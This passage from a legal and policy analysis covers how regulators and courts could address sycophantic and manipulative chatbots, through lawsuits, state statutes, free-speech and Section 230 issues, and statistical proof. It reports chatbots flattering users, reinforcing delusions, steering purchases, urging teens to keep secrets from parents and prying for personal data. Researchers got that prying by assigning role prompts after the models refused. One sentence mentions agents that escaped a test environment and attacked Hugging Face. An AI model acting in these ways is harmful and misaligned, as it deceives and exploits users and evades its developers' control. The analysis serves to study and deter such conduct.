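However, the letter cites only DarkBench, the 2025 test of 14 models by Kran and colleagues, for the claim that sycophantic replies are dark patterns. A benchmark of how often models flatter people can't establish that a statute prohibits flattery. The letter also defines a delusional output as one that is "either false or likely to mislead the user". A court would need a narrower test, because this definition would include a wrong train time.

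The 16 demands are more precise. Companies should test for sycophancy before release, train the people who rate replies to recognise it, and recall a model if they cannot control the problem. They should keep safety decisions separate from "revenue optimization", display a permanent warning beside the text box, and notify users who have received a potentially harmful reply.

The letter was not binding. It asked the companies for commitments by 16 January 2026, but their replies do not appear to be public. OpenAI responded to later lawsuits by saying it had built protections for teenagers and would continue to improve them.

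### The suits against Character.AI and OpenAI

Kentucky sued Character Technologies and its two founders on 8 January 2026, before the letter's deadline. According to Bot Mutiny's *Kentucky Sues Character.AI and Its Founders Over Child Safety, Complaint Shows* (2026), the state alleges that the company marketed Character.AI as safe for young people while exposing them to sexual content, self-harm material and manipulation. Some of its chatbots allegedly called themselves therapists or doctors.

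Kentucky complains about both the design and the replies. It alleges that the company built the platform to entice children, partly with chatbots modelled on characters from shows such as *Paw Patrol*. The state wants $2,000 for each wilful violation, so intent could affect the size of the penalty. Bot Mutiny reports no ruling on the allegations and says the company later filed for bankruptcy. Bankruptcy normally stops lawsuits against a company, but it doesn't stop a state from enforcing its consumer law. The state may still have trouble collecting the money.

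Eight states sued OpenAI in their own courts on 14 October 2026: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Florida had sued in June, and a group of 42 states led by New York is investigating the company. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the eight states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to be agreeable so that users would trust it, and that the chatbot then reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and helped people plan violence.

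Five of the eight states had signed the letter that described sycophancy as unintended, and OpenAI could quote it in its defence. The two positions can be consistent, because a company can deliberately train a chatbot to be agreeable without intending it to endorse a delusion. But the states will need to make clear whether they are alleging that OpenAI intended the agreeableness or the endorsement of delusions.

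They may not have to prove either one. The main claim is that OpenAI misled people about how safe ChatGPT was, so the replies serve as evidence that its public statements were false. The FTC used the same approach against DoNotPay's "robot lawyer". Opsahl (2026), in *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, reports that Iowa's case also alleges that OpenAI failed to give proper warnings or restrict minors' use of the product.

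Arizona alleges that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents the same things, according to *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (Levy, 2026). The alleged conduct resembles Reply C but, if evidence supports the claim, would be much more serious than that reply's one unnecessary question about medication.

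OpenAI responds that its teen version has safeguards against content such as self-harm and violence, and that teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT. Neither point addresses a complaint about Reply A, because a chatbot can praise a hopeless business plan in a one-minute conversation with an adult.

The states want changes to how ChatGPT works as well as money, and Arkansas is seeking $10,000 per violation and a pause in testing advanced models (Stan, 2026, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*). The states are copying a strategy that succeeded against Meta. In 2026 a New Mexico jury imposed $375 million in penalties for misleading the public about children's safety on Meta's platforms, and a judge later added $567 million in other relief.

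In November 2026 California brought a different case against OpenAI under the state's Unfair Competition Law, over the agents that had escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face. Nobody had ordered the attack, but the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls it "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested dangerous models in a flawed environment. The same reasoning could apply to a developer that trains on thumbs-up ratings without testing for flattery. By early December, no court appeared to have ruled on the merits of any of these cases against OpenAI.

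### Statutes written for chatbots

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, applies to companion chatbots, which can sustain a human-like relationship with a user over many conversations. Operators must have a protocol to prevent their chatbots from producing suicide and self-harm content. If they know a user is a minor, they must also take reasonable measures against sexual content and remind the user every three hours to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

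SB 243 therefore restricts certain outputs but contains no general ban on flattery or manipulation. Morgan Lewis' *Washington and Oregon Regulate AI Companions* (2026) contrasts it with the Washington and Oregon laws, which restrict manipulative ways of keeping people engaged.

Washington's law takes effect on 1 January 2027. When the user is a minor, operators will have to take "reasonable measures to prohibit the use of manipulative engagement techniques", as Mayer Brown (2026) quotes the enacted law. This covers techniques that cause the chatbot to begin or prolong an emotional relationship with the user. Washington State Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) lists eight examples, three of which contain the word "designed".

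| Provision | Operative words | What it restricts |
|---|---|---|
| California's privacy rules | An interface that "has the effect of substantially subverting or impairing" choice | A design, judged by its effect |
| California's SB 243 | A protocol to prevent suicide and self-harm content | An output, through a required procedure |
| Washington, on praise | "excessive praise designed to foster emotional attachment or prolong use" | An output with a purpose |
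| Washington, on secrecy | "Encouraging minors to withhold information from parents" | An output, whatever its purpose |
| Washington, on money | Asking for purchases "framed as necessary to maintain the relationship" | An output, judged by its wording |

A company could argue that praise nobody chose was not "designed" to do anything. If users' ratings rewarded the praise because it kept them talking, the state might respond that training gave it that function. Klenk's account of manipulation would support the state's argument, but in ordinary English "designed" implies a designer. The ban on encouraging secrecy avoids this problem because an investigator only has to read the chatbot's reply.

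The list covers little of Reply A. The user must be a minor or the chatbot must be directed at minors, and a single compliment about a business plan probably doesn't create an emotional relationship. The list would cover Reply B only if the chatbot presented buying the app as necessary to its friendship with the user, and it doesn't cover Reply C. The House text also excludes most customer-service bots, so it would not usually apply to a shop's chatbot.

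As introduced, the bill would have required operators simply to "prohibit the use" of these techniques, but legislators softened this to "reasonable measures". Under that version, a developer that tests its model carefully has a defence if the model still produces a manipulative reply, and a child who receives the reply may have no remedy.

A breach of the Washington law also counts as an unfair or deceptive act under the state's Consumer Protection Act. Consumers can sue under that act for injuries to their business or property. A financial loss would therefore qualify, but emotional distress alone would not, even though the Washington law addresses children's emotional dependence.

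Reason Foundation's *Washington’s companion chatbot bill leaves important details open-ended* (2026) objected that the bill's definitions were too vague and called for objective, testable requirements based on product features. For example, an operator can measure how often its chatbot praises bad work, but the law doesn't specify what rate counts as "excessive praise."

### Federal attempts to override state law

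Congress can override state laws on AI, and the technology industry has asked it to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. In December 2025, two days after the attorneys general's letter, President Trump signed an executive order creating a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also told officials to propose a national law that would replace many of the state laws, but not those on child safety.

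An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. The administration would need an act of Congress or a successful lawsuit, and general consumer laws are hard to override because they apply to every business. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach complained when he announced his suit against OpenAI in October 2026 that Congress had "deliberated about AI for more than a year" (Carolino, 2026, *OpenAI faces suits for harming kids in Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia*).

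### Whether a reply is protected speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits how far federal and state governments can restrict speech. A company could argue that a chatbot's replies are speech because they express ideas in words, and that users have a right to receive them. A law against praising bad business plans would then restrict speech because of its content. Courts usually uphold such a law only if it serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary.

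This defence is weaker for Reply B because of the rules on commercial speech, which is mainly speech that proposes a sale. In *Central Hudson* (1980), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution does not protect misleading commercial speech. A company that recommends its own bookkeeping app to a customer comes close to advertising it. If the recommendation misleads the customer, a state can prohibit it without proving intent.

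The provider could answer that nobody at the company was trying to sell anything. Courts consider economic motive when they decide whether speech is commercial, so the control version of Reply B is easier to classify as commercial. But the original recommends one of the company's products by name to someone looking for such a product, and that may be enough to make it commercial speech.

Reply A gives an opinion of someone else's business and does not propose a sale. The Supreme Court has refused to deny statements constitutional protection merely because they are false. Fraud is an exception, but it normally requires a knowingly false statement and an intent to mislead, and the original Reply A had neither. An effect test is therefore easier to defend constitutionally when it is applied to a sales pitch than when it is applied to flattery.

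A state could respond by comparing the chatbot to a careless accountant. If an accountant approved the same plan without checking the costs, the client could sue for malpractice even though the advice consisted only of words. The comparison is most convincing when a company sells its chatbot as a business adviser, and less convincing for a general chatbot, whose users ask about subjects as varied as cooking and religion.

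For Reply C, a state could regulate what the recruitment site does with the medical details without restricting what the chatbot may ask. Such a rule could still raise constitutional objections.

The lack of a human decision helps a company under an intent test but may hurt its free-speech defence. In *Moody v. NetChoice*, a 2024 Supreme Court case about social media, Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether the First Amendment protects a platform's choices in the same way when AI makes them without a human expressing a view. A company that tells a court "nobody here chose to praise the plan" will find it harder to claim that the praise expresses the company's views. In the control version, somebody chose to praise every plan, so the company has a stronger claim to be the speaker.

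*Garcia v. Character Technologies* was an early test of this defence. Megan Garcia sued after the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI. In May 2025, Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, wrote that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was speech. In her view, the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should count as speech, but she let it rely on its users' right to receive speech.

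Conway also allowed a claim under Florida's law on deceptive and unfair practices, and product-liability claims about defects in the app rather than ideas or expressions within it. That line is hard to draw for sycophancy, because a single flattering sentence looks like expression, but a training process that makes the model flatter almost everyone looks like a defect.

The ruling decided only which claims could continue, so it left the constitutional question open. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before an appeal court could review the ruling. OpenAI can still argue that ChatGPT's replies are speech, and *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* predicts that it will.

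The First Amendment could also limit a statute on dark patterns, as the *NetChoice v. Bonta* litigation shows. NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, challenged California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act. One provision barred companies from using dark patterns to lead children into actions that a company had reason to know were "materially detrimental" to the children's well-being. NetChoice argued, among other things, that companies could not tell what this wording prohibited.

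In August 2024 the federal appeals court for California kept a different part of the act blocked, because it would have made companies report on the risk that children would see harmful content. The judges thought it unclear whether dark patterns were protected speech, and sent that question back to the lower court. In March 2025 the lower court blocked the entire act again, and California appealed.

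The rule against vague laws is especially strict for laws that restrict speech, because people who are unsure what is illegal may say less than the law allows. Washington's term "excessive praise" could face the same objection as California's "materially detrimental". A limit based on an agreed test would make it clearer to companies what is illegal, but it would also make it more obvious that the state was regulating the content of replies.

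Courts have recently been more willing to accept rules on how platforms select content for children. Law360's *Social Media Giants Denied Pause Of Calif. Kids Algorithm Law* reports that a federal judge refused in August 2026 to block a California law on personalised feeds, reasoning that algorithms that predict what people will find interesting are not protected speech. Two months earlier, an appeals court upheld Ohio's restrictions on minors' use of social media. Masnick and Gellis, in *netchoice*, criticise that ruling as driven by moral panic. These cases are only partly relevant to chatbots, because a feed arranges other people's posts while a language model writes the text.

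The states' main claim against OpenAI avoids much of this dispute. A company's advertisement that its product is safe is ordinary commercial speech, which a state can punish if it misleads people, so the court may not have to decide whether the chatbot's replies are protected. But the claim depends on what the company promised. A provider that never said its chatbot could assess business plans would be harder to sue over Reply A.

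### Section 230 and text that a model writes

The difference between selecting and writing text matters even more under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law. Section 230 prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of "information provided by another information content provider", and it overrides inconsistent state laws. For example, a forum's owner is usually not liable if someone else posts a false review of a bookkeeping app there.

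The protection covers only information provided by someone else. Under the statute, a content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. A company whose model writes a new sentence praising a business plan seems at least partly responsible for that sentence. At a 2023 Supreme Court hearing, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated text could go beyond selecting or arranging other people's content and so fall outside the protection.

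A company's two main counter-arguments are that the model merely recombines text that other people wrote, and that the user created the reply by asking for it. Neither is convincing for Reply A, because the training text did not contain an assessment of this user's plan, and the user asked whether the plan was good without telling the chatbot what to conclude. Qchex failed with a similar argument about its users' input, although that case was not decided under Section 230.

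Some replies would be harder to classify. If a chatbot searches the web and quotes a false review word for word, the company may have protection for the quotation because it comes from someone else. If the chatbot adds that the app is the best choice for this user, that recommendation is its own text. Reply B could contain both, so a court might have to separate the quoted review from the advice built on it. Reply C is a question the model generated without any information from a third party.

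Claims about design can sometimes proceed even against services that publish other people's content. In June 2026 a federal judge let 29 states pursue claims that Meta had designed Facebook and Instagram to addict children (Mion, 2026, *Judge lets states pursue claims that Meta designed Facebook and Instagram*). In August a federal appeals court allowed other lawsuits against companies including Meta and TikTok to continue, although the companies claimed immunity under Section 230 (NewsRadio 630 WLAP, 2026, *Appeals Court Allows Social Media Safety Lawsuits To Proceed*). A chatbot provider would therefore have trouble using Section 230 to defeat a claim about how it trained its model, even if a court accepted that some of the model's replies came from other people.

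## How a regulator could prove the effect of replies that vary

A company that has lost its arguments about intent, free speech and Section 230 can still demand proof of the replies' effect, and that proof is harder to find when the replies vary. In *Who profits when AI earns your trust?*, Goutbeek (2026) expects existing EU rules to be hard to enforce against AI companions, partly because much of the harm occurs in private conversations and affects users unevenly.

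A regulator has to establish how often the chatbot gives a manipulative reply and how much such a reply changes what people do. Testers can measure the frequency by asking the chatbot questions. Measuring the effect on decisions requires evidence about people, such as an experiment or the company's sales records.

### One reply, a rate and a comparison

One saved reply can be enough evidence if the law prohibits a single false statement, as the UCPD did when UPC gave Szabó the wrong date. If a shop's chatbot calls a treadmill ideal for bad knees, the investigator should save the whole conversation, the date and the account's memory settings, because the company may say that the user asked for an exaggeration. But one reply doesn't show how the chatbot usually behaves, so it would be weak evidence that flattery is a regular feature of an interface, and would do little to rebut a company's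 claim that the manipulation is "merely incidental" under the AI Act.

For Reply A, the praise for a bad business plan, a regulator needs to measure how often the chatbot praises bad plans and how often it praises good ones. Suppose testers write 100 hopeless plans, then make a profitable version of each by changing only the production cost. The chatbot praises 90 of the profitable plans and 85 of the hopeless ones. Of the 175 plans it praises, 49 per cent are hopeless, compared with 50 per cent of all the plans, so a user learns almost nothing about a plan from the praise. The regulator doesn't need a neutral chatbot for comparison, because it can use the replies to the profitable plans.

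Reply C, in which the chatbot asks about illnesses while helping with a cover letter, is an even simpler case. The letter doesn't need medical details, so the chatbot should almost never ask for them. Testers can use CVs without employment gaps to rule out the company's best excuse, that the chatbot was trying to explain a gap.

Reply B is the hardest of the three to measure, because the provider's bookkeeping app may be the best choice for some users, and an honest chatbot would recommend it to them. A regulator therefore has to compare the chatbot's answers with what a neutral system would have recommended.

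### A thousand answers about bookkeeping apps

Suppose the regulator collects 1,000 answers to requests for a bookkeeping app, and the chatbot recommends its maker's own app in 18 per cent of them. A neutral baseline, also measured with 1,000 answers, gives 12 per cent. The 95 per cent interval for the gap is:

(0.18 − 0.12) ± 1.96 × √(0.18 × 0.82/1,000 + 0.12 × 0.88/1,000)

The gap is 6 percentage points, give or take 3.1, which gives an interval of about 2.9 to 9.1 points. If testers repeated the whole exercise many times, about 95 per cent of the intervals they calculated this way would contain the true gap. This interval excludes zero, so random variation between answers is unlikely to explain the difference.

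If users send the chatbot two million such requests a month, a gap of 6 points means about 120,000 extra recommendations a month, with an interval of about 58,000 to 182,000. This estimate would help a regulator show that the tilt is a regular feature of the software. It would also help the FTC argue that a small harm to each user adds up to a substantial injury.

The regulator can use these figures to prove that the tilt affected many people, but not to identify any of them. Of every 18 recommendations of the provider's app, a neutral system would have made 12 anyway. A user who sues over one recommendation can therefore show only a one-in-three chance that the tilt caused it, which isn't enough for a court that requires causation to be more likely than not.

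The 120,000 extra recommendations would produce fewer than 120,000 extra purchases, because some users ignore the advice, some ask the same question three times, and some would have bought the app anyway. If one extra recommendation in twenty led to a subscription the user would not otherwise have bought, the tilt would produce 6,000 subscriptions a month. A court can't tell from the count of answers whether the true proportion is one in twenty or zero.

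The calculation also assumes 1,000 independent answers. If the testers wrote only 50 prompts and sent each one 20 times, the answers to each prompt would tend to resemble one another. Statisticians correct for this by multiplying the variance by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ (rho) measures how similar they are, from zero to one. With m = 20 and ρ = 0.2, the variance is 4.8 times as large, and the interval widens to about −0.8 to 12.8 points. Because the interval now includes zero, the company could reasonably say that the test had shown nothing. Using more prompts and fewer repeats would avoid the problem, and sending the same prompts to the neutral system would reduce it.

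### How the choice of prompts and baseline can bias the result

The choice of prompts can produce the entire gap. Suppose the chatbot recommends its maker's app 50 per cent of the time when the user mentions the company and 10 per cent otherwise. If a fifth of the test prompts mention the company, the overall rate is 18 per cent. If only one in twenty real requests does, the rate among real users is 12 per cent, the same as the baseline.

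Testers can also make a bias appear or disappear by changing the information they supply. The brand preference in *Incumbent Advantage* appeared only between otherwise identical products, so a regulator who lists identical apps may find an enormous bias, while a company that lists every feature and price may find none. The fairest test uses the wording and amount of detail that real users provide.

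In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) took 117 product questions from public collections of chatbot conversations. They sent each question three times to ChatGPT and Google's Gemini, through both the public websites and the APIs that software developers use. They also ran the questions through Google Search, which sometimes shows an AI-written overview. For 27 to 40 per cent of the questions, depending on the service, some of the three answers called a product the best and others did not.

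The answers on the websites also differed from those through the APIs. When ChatGPT received the same question through both channels a fraction of a second apart, its answers shared on average only 12 per cent of their displayed source websites. An API is cheaper and easier to test, but a regulator that relies on it may be measuring answers that consumers never see. The questions are also limited as evidence because the people in those collections were unusually interested in technology.

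A regulator who claims that Reply B looked like an impartial comparison would need to record how the reply worded its recommendation as well as which product it chose, because consumers may read a personal recommendation differently from a list of options. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference, such as "my pick", in 79 per cent of the answers that recommended products, compared with 7 per cent for Gemini.

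Nobody can observe a perfectly neutral chatbot, and every substitute for one has a weakness.

| Possible baseline for Reply B | Weakness |
|---|---|
| An equal chance for every suitable app | A better app deserves more than an equal share |
| Other companies' chatbots | They may share the same bias or favour their own makers' products |
| Independent reviewers' choices | Reviewers disagree and may not know what each user needs |
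| The same model with the apps' names hidden | Real users don't supply a list of anonymous apps |
| The model before fine-tuning | It leaves out any tilt from the original training text, and usually only the company can test it |

The choice of baseline can decide the case. If rival chatbots recommend the provider's app 15 per cent of the time, the gap shrinks to 3 points and the interval runs from about −0.3 to 6.3. A regulator should choose several baselines before seeing any results. It should also publish how many products it tested, because testing 20 unbiased products will on average produce one "significant" gap by chance.

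### Experiments on people's decisions

Research on ordinary dark patterns offers a model for proving an effect on decisions. In *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021) offered people a data protection and identity theft plan and randomly varied the screens they saw. According to slides that Strahilevitz (2022) showed California's privacy regulator, the plan was accepted by 11 per cent of the control group, 26 per cent of those who saw mild dark patterns and 42 per cent of those who saw aggressive ones. Counting participants who quit partway through as refusals lowers the last two figures to 25 and 37 per cent.

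Because chance decided who saw which screens, the design is the best explanation for the difference. This difference corresponds closely to material distortion under the UCPD, since some people accepted a product they would otherwise have refused. The control group is essential because a high acceptance rate alone would have proved little. In a field experiment on cookie banners, Farronato, Fradkin and Lin (2024) found that people accepted all cookies more than half the time even without dark patterns.

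A regulator can adapt this method to a chatbot by saving a random sample of its replies, then showing those replies to one group and neutral versions to another. The chatbot's output varies, but the saved replies are as fixed as a screen. The sample has to be random because an experiment with the ten worst replies would show only what the chatbot does at its worst.

**Goodbyes.** De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) used fixed replies in this way in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first sent 1,200 farewell messages to six companion apps. Five of the apps replied manipulatively 37.4 per cent of the time on average, for example by making the user feel guilty about leaving. The sixth, a wellness app called Flourish, never did. Including Flourish would lower the average to 31 per cent.

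They then had 1,161 people chat with a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and say goodbye. In the control group, the chatbot wished people a peaceful day, and they stayed another 16 seconds on average. When it instead answered "before you go, I want to say one more thing", people stayed 98 seconds. The average number of messages sent after the goodbye rose from 0.23 to 3.6. Curiosity helped explain this increase, but enjoyment did not. In a sample of participants who kept writing after various manipulative replies, three-quarters repeated that they wanted to leave.

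This is good evidence of an effect on the decision to keep using a service, which the proposed Digital Fairness Act would treat as a transactional decision. The repeated attempts to leave could also support a claim of impaired freedom under the UCPD's rule on aggressive practices. But an extra 82 seconds is not a substantial injury under American law, and the friendly control message may have encouraged people to leave. De Freitas and colleagues also say Flourish's clean record supports the view that design intent influences apps' replies. One app isn't enough to establish that, but a regulator applying an effect test wouldn't have to prove any link to intent.

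The experiments on sycophancy concern judgement rather than purchases. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 participants in total. In one, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who received endorsement rated themselves about 25 per cent more in the right and were about 10 per cent less willing to repair the relationship. In letters to the other person, 50 per cent of participants who had received sycophantic replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75 per cent of the rest.

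These results could help show the distorted behaviour that the AI Act requires, but they don't show the significant harm it also requires. Participants often described the sycophantic models as "objective" or "honest", which would help the FTC argue that reasonable people take a chatbot's praise as a real assessment. Telling people that a reply came from an AI didn't weaken its influence on their judgement, so a label saying "AI-generated" is a poor defence. To show that flattery leads people to invest €8,000, a regulator would need a similar experiment with business plans and money.

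The comparison also lacks a neutral condition, so some of the difference may come from criticism making people more apologetic. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval partly because people often read supposedly neutral replies as approval. A later experiment by Hall and Hart with 438 people included an unmodified popular chatbot. According to Jason Lee's article in *Prism Agenda* (2026), this chatbot had much the same effect as one told to agree on how much people enjoyed the conversation and how deeply they thought about their problem. This suggests that ordinary chatbots are closer to the agreeable version, but it doesn't show how they affect users' belief that they are right.

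**Purchases.** Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) come closest to Reply B in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*. They asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book using either a search page or a chatbot. A computer picked a fifth of the books at random as "sponsored", so differences in quality could not explain the results.

| How the system promoted sponsored books | Participants who chose one |
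|---|---|
| Search page listed them first | 22.4% |
| Chatbot listed them first, in neutral words | 26.8% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade | 61.2% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot had instructions to persuade subtly | 40.7% |

The instruction to persuade raised the share by 34 points over neutral descriptions, so roughly a third of the participants chose differently because of it, which is strong evidence of a changed transactional decision. Only 22 per cent of the main persuasion group noticed any bias, and the labels made no statistically significant difference to their choices. The company's best reply is that people seemed content. Participants could swap their book for a dollar, and those whom the chatbot had persuaded kept it about as often as everyone else. Even after the researchers revealed the promotion, the share keeping their books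 fell by only about 5 points. But the UCPD's test is whether consumers decided differently, which they can do without regretting it.

These chatbots were told to promote the books, so the experiment tests the control version of Reply B. The same words should affect a reader equally whether or not somebody ordered them, but an unintended tilt may produce milder words. If the chatbot merely puts the provider's app first, the experiment suggests a small effect or none. The experiment also used books costing under $10, which are a weak guide to business software. The persuasive chatbots wrote on average 67 more words about a sponsored book than about the others, and they attached warnings to the others far more often. A regulator could check the 1,000 answers about bookkeeping apps for these patterns, then test a random sample of the answers on people who have to choose an app.

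**Disclosure.** For Reply C, *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots. Chatbots instructed to seek personal information obtained significantly more of it than unmodified ones. Sympathy and shared stories worked best and raised little concern about privacy. The result could support a claim under the DSA that such questions impair free and informed decisions. The GDPR's limit on unnecessary data applies without that proof.

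Again, the manipulation was deliberate. The models refused direct instructions to collect personal data, so the researchers got them to do it by giving them roles such as "detective". The experiment shows that people answer such a chatbot's questions, but it does not measure how often ordinary chatbots pry for personal data.

Consumer law doesn't require any of these experiments, because a likely effect is enough under both the UCPD and Section 5. Evidence about people with serious mental health problems will remain scarce in any case. Goutbeek warns that studying the harms in clinical settings would make the chatbots medical devices under EU law, subject to all the rules for such devices.

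### Records that only the company holds

The company may already have run the experiment a regulator needs, by releasing a new model to a random half of its customers. The other half is a control group, and the sales records show what people in each group bought. If the new model recommends the provider's app more often and its users also buy more subscriptions, the regulator has evidence from real purchases. The two versions may differ in other ways, so the regulator would still have to rule out a price cut or a better app as the cause.

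Conversation logs can settle the argument about prompts, because they show how often real users mention the company. Training records may reveal the cause, such as thumbs-up ratings counting for more than accuracy. Complaints can prove that a company had warning of a problem, as they did for Epic Games. But they are a poor measure of how common the problem is, because people rarely complain about flattery they enjoyed or a bias they didn't notice. In research by De Freitas and colleagues, the most effective farewell message left people no more inclined than the control message did to hold the company liable.

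Several authorities can demand such records.

| Authority | What it can obtain | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| National consumer authorities in the EU | Any relevant documents or data, inspections, and test purchases under a cover identity | EU law guarantees these powers only for cross-border cases; the rest depends on national law |
| The Commission, under the DSA | Information, inspections, and access to databases and algorithms with explanations | Very large platforms and search engines only |
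| The AI Office, under the AI Act | Documents about general-purpose models, and access to test them | Reaches the model's provider, not the shop that deploys it |
| Data protection authorities | All the information they need, including personal data | The case must concern the use of personal data |
| The FTC | Documents, written answers and testimony | If the company refuses, the agency has to ask a court to enforce the demand |

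A regulator can only demand records that exist. A small shop may have its chatbot's system prompt but nothing about the model's training, and a provider may have deleted old conversations to protect privacy. The logs also contain private information about people who have nothing to do with the case, so a regulator should ask for totals or redacted samples where those would do. It should also ask for specific items, such as every test in which the share of answers recommending the company's own products changed, because a demand for "all documents about manipulation" would not cover an A/B test that the company filed under "retention".

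Such records can provide evidence of intent in a case that began without any. An investigator looking for the effect of Reply B may find the analyst's report from March and the manager's decision in April to keep the tilt. The regulator doesn't need these documents to prove a misleading practice, but they could justify a larger fine. Records can also help the company, because an authority that sees evidence of thorough tests for flattery might order a repair without a fine.

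If the records don't show that the company knew about the effect, the regulator can make sure it knows from then on by sending it the 18 per cent figure, the prompts and the calculation.

### Models that change before the case ends

By the time a case reaches court, the company will probably have replaced the model and can argue that the findings describe software nobody uses any more. This objection has some merit, especially against an order about future behaviour. OpenAI released its flattering GPT-4o update and began withdrawing it within four days, so a test that collected answers over a month could have mixed several versions and described none of them accurately.

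A regulator can deal with updates by treating each version as a separate product with its own dates. It should collect its 1,000 answers within a short period, record the date and time of each, and send the same prompts again after an update. A fall from 18 to 12 per cent would suggest that the company had repaired the tilt, and an order might no longer be necessary. If the second figure were 17 per cent, the company would have trouble arguing that the first result was out of date. Neither result changes what happened to people while the earlier version was in use, which is the period that a fine or a claim for compensation concerns.

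It can be difficult for people outside the company to identify which version of a chatbot is answering. Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues found that ChatGPT didn't show logged-out users which model they were using. The chatbot named one when the researchers asked, but they couldn't verify the answer. Developers can often select a fixed version through an API, but its answers may not match those on the website. The regulator therefore needs the company's release records, and should ask the company early to preserve the old model, its system prompt and its search settings.

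Model updates can help a regulator prove an effect. If the share of answers recommending the provider's app jumps after an update on 3 May, and subscriptions from chatbot users jump in the same week while subscriptions from other customers stay level, the update is a plausible cause. A gradual rollout to randomly chosen users would provide stronger evidence.

A company that knows the prompts used in repeated testing can train its model to answer them well, so regulators would have to keep some prompts secret and replace them regularly. Goutbeek proposes independent assessments of AI companions modelled on Euro NCAP, which crash-tests new cars and publishes ratings. Unlike cars, chatbots can change a lot after testing, so a chatbot programme would have to repeat its tests whenever a company changed the model, the system prompt or the memory feature.
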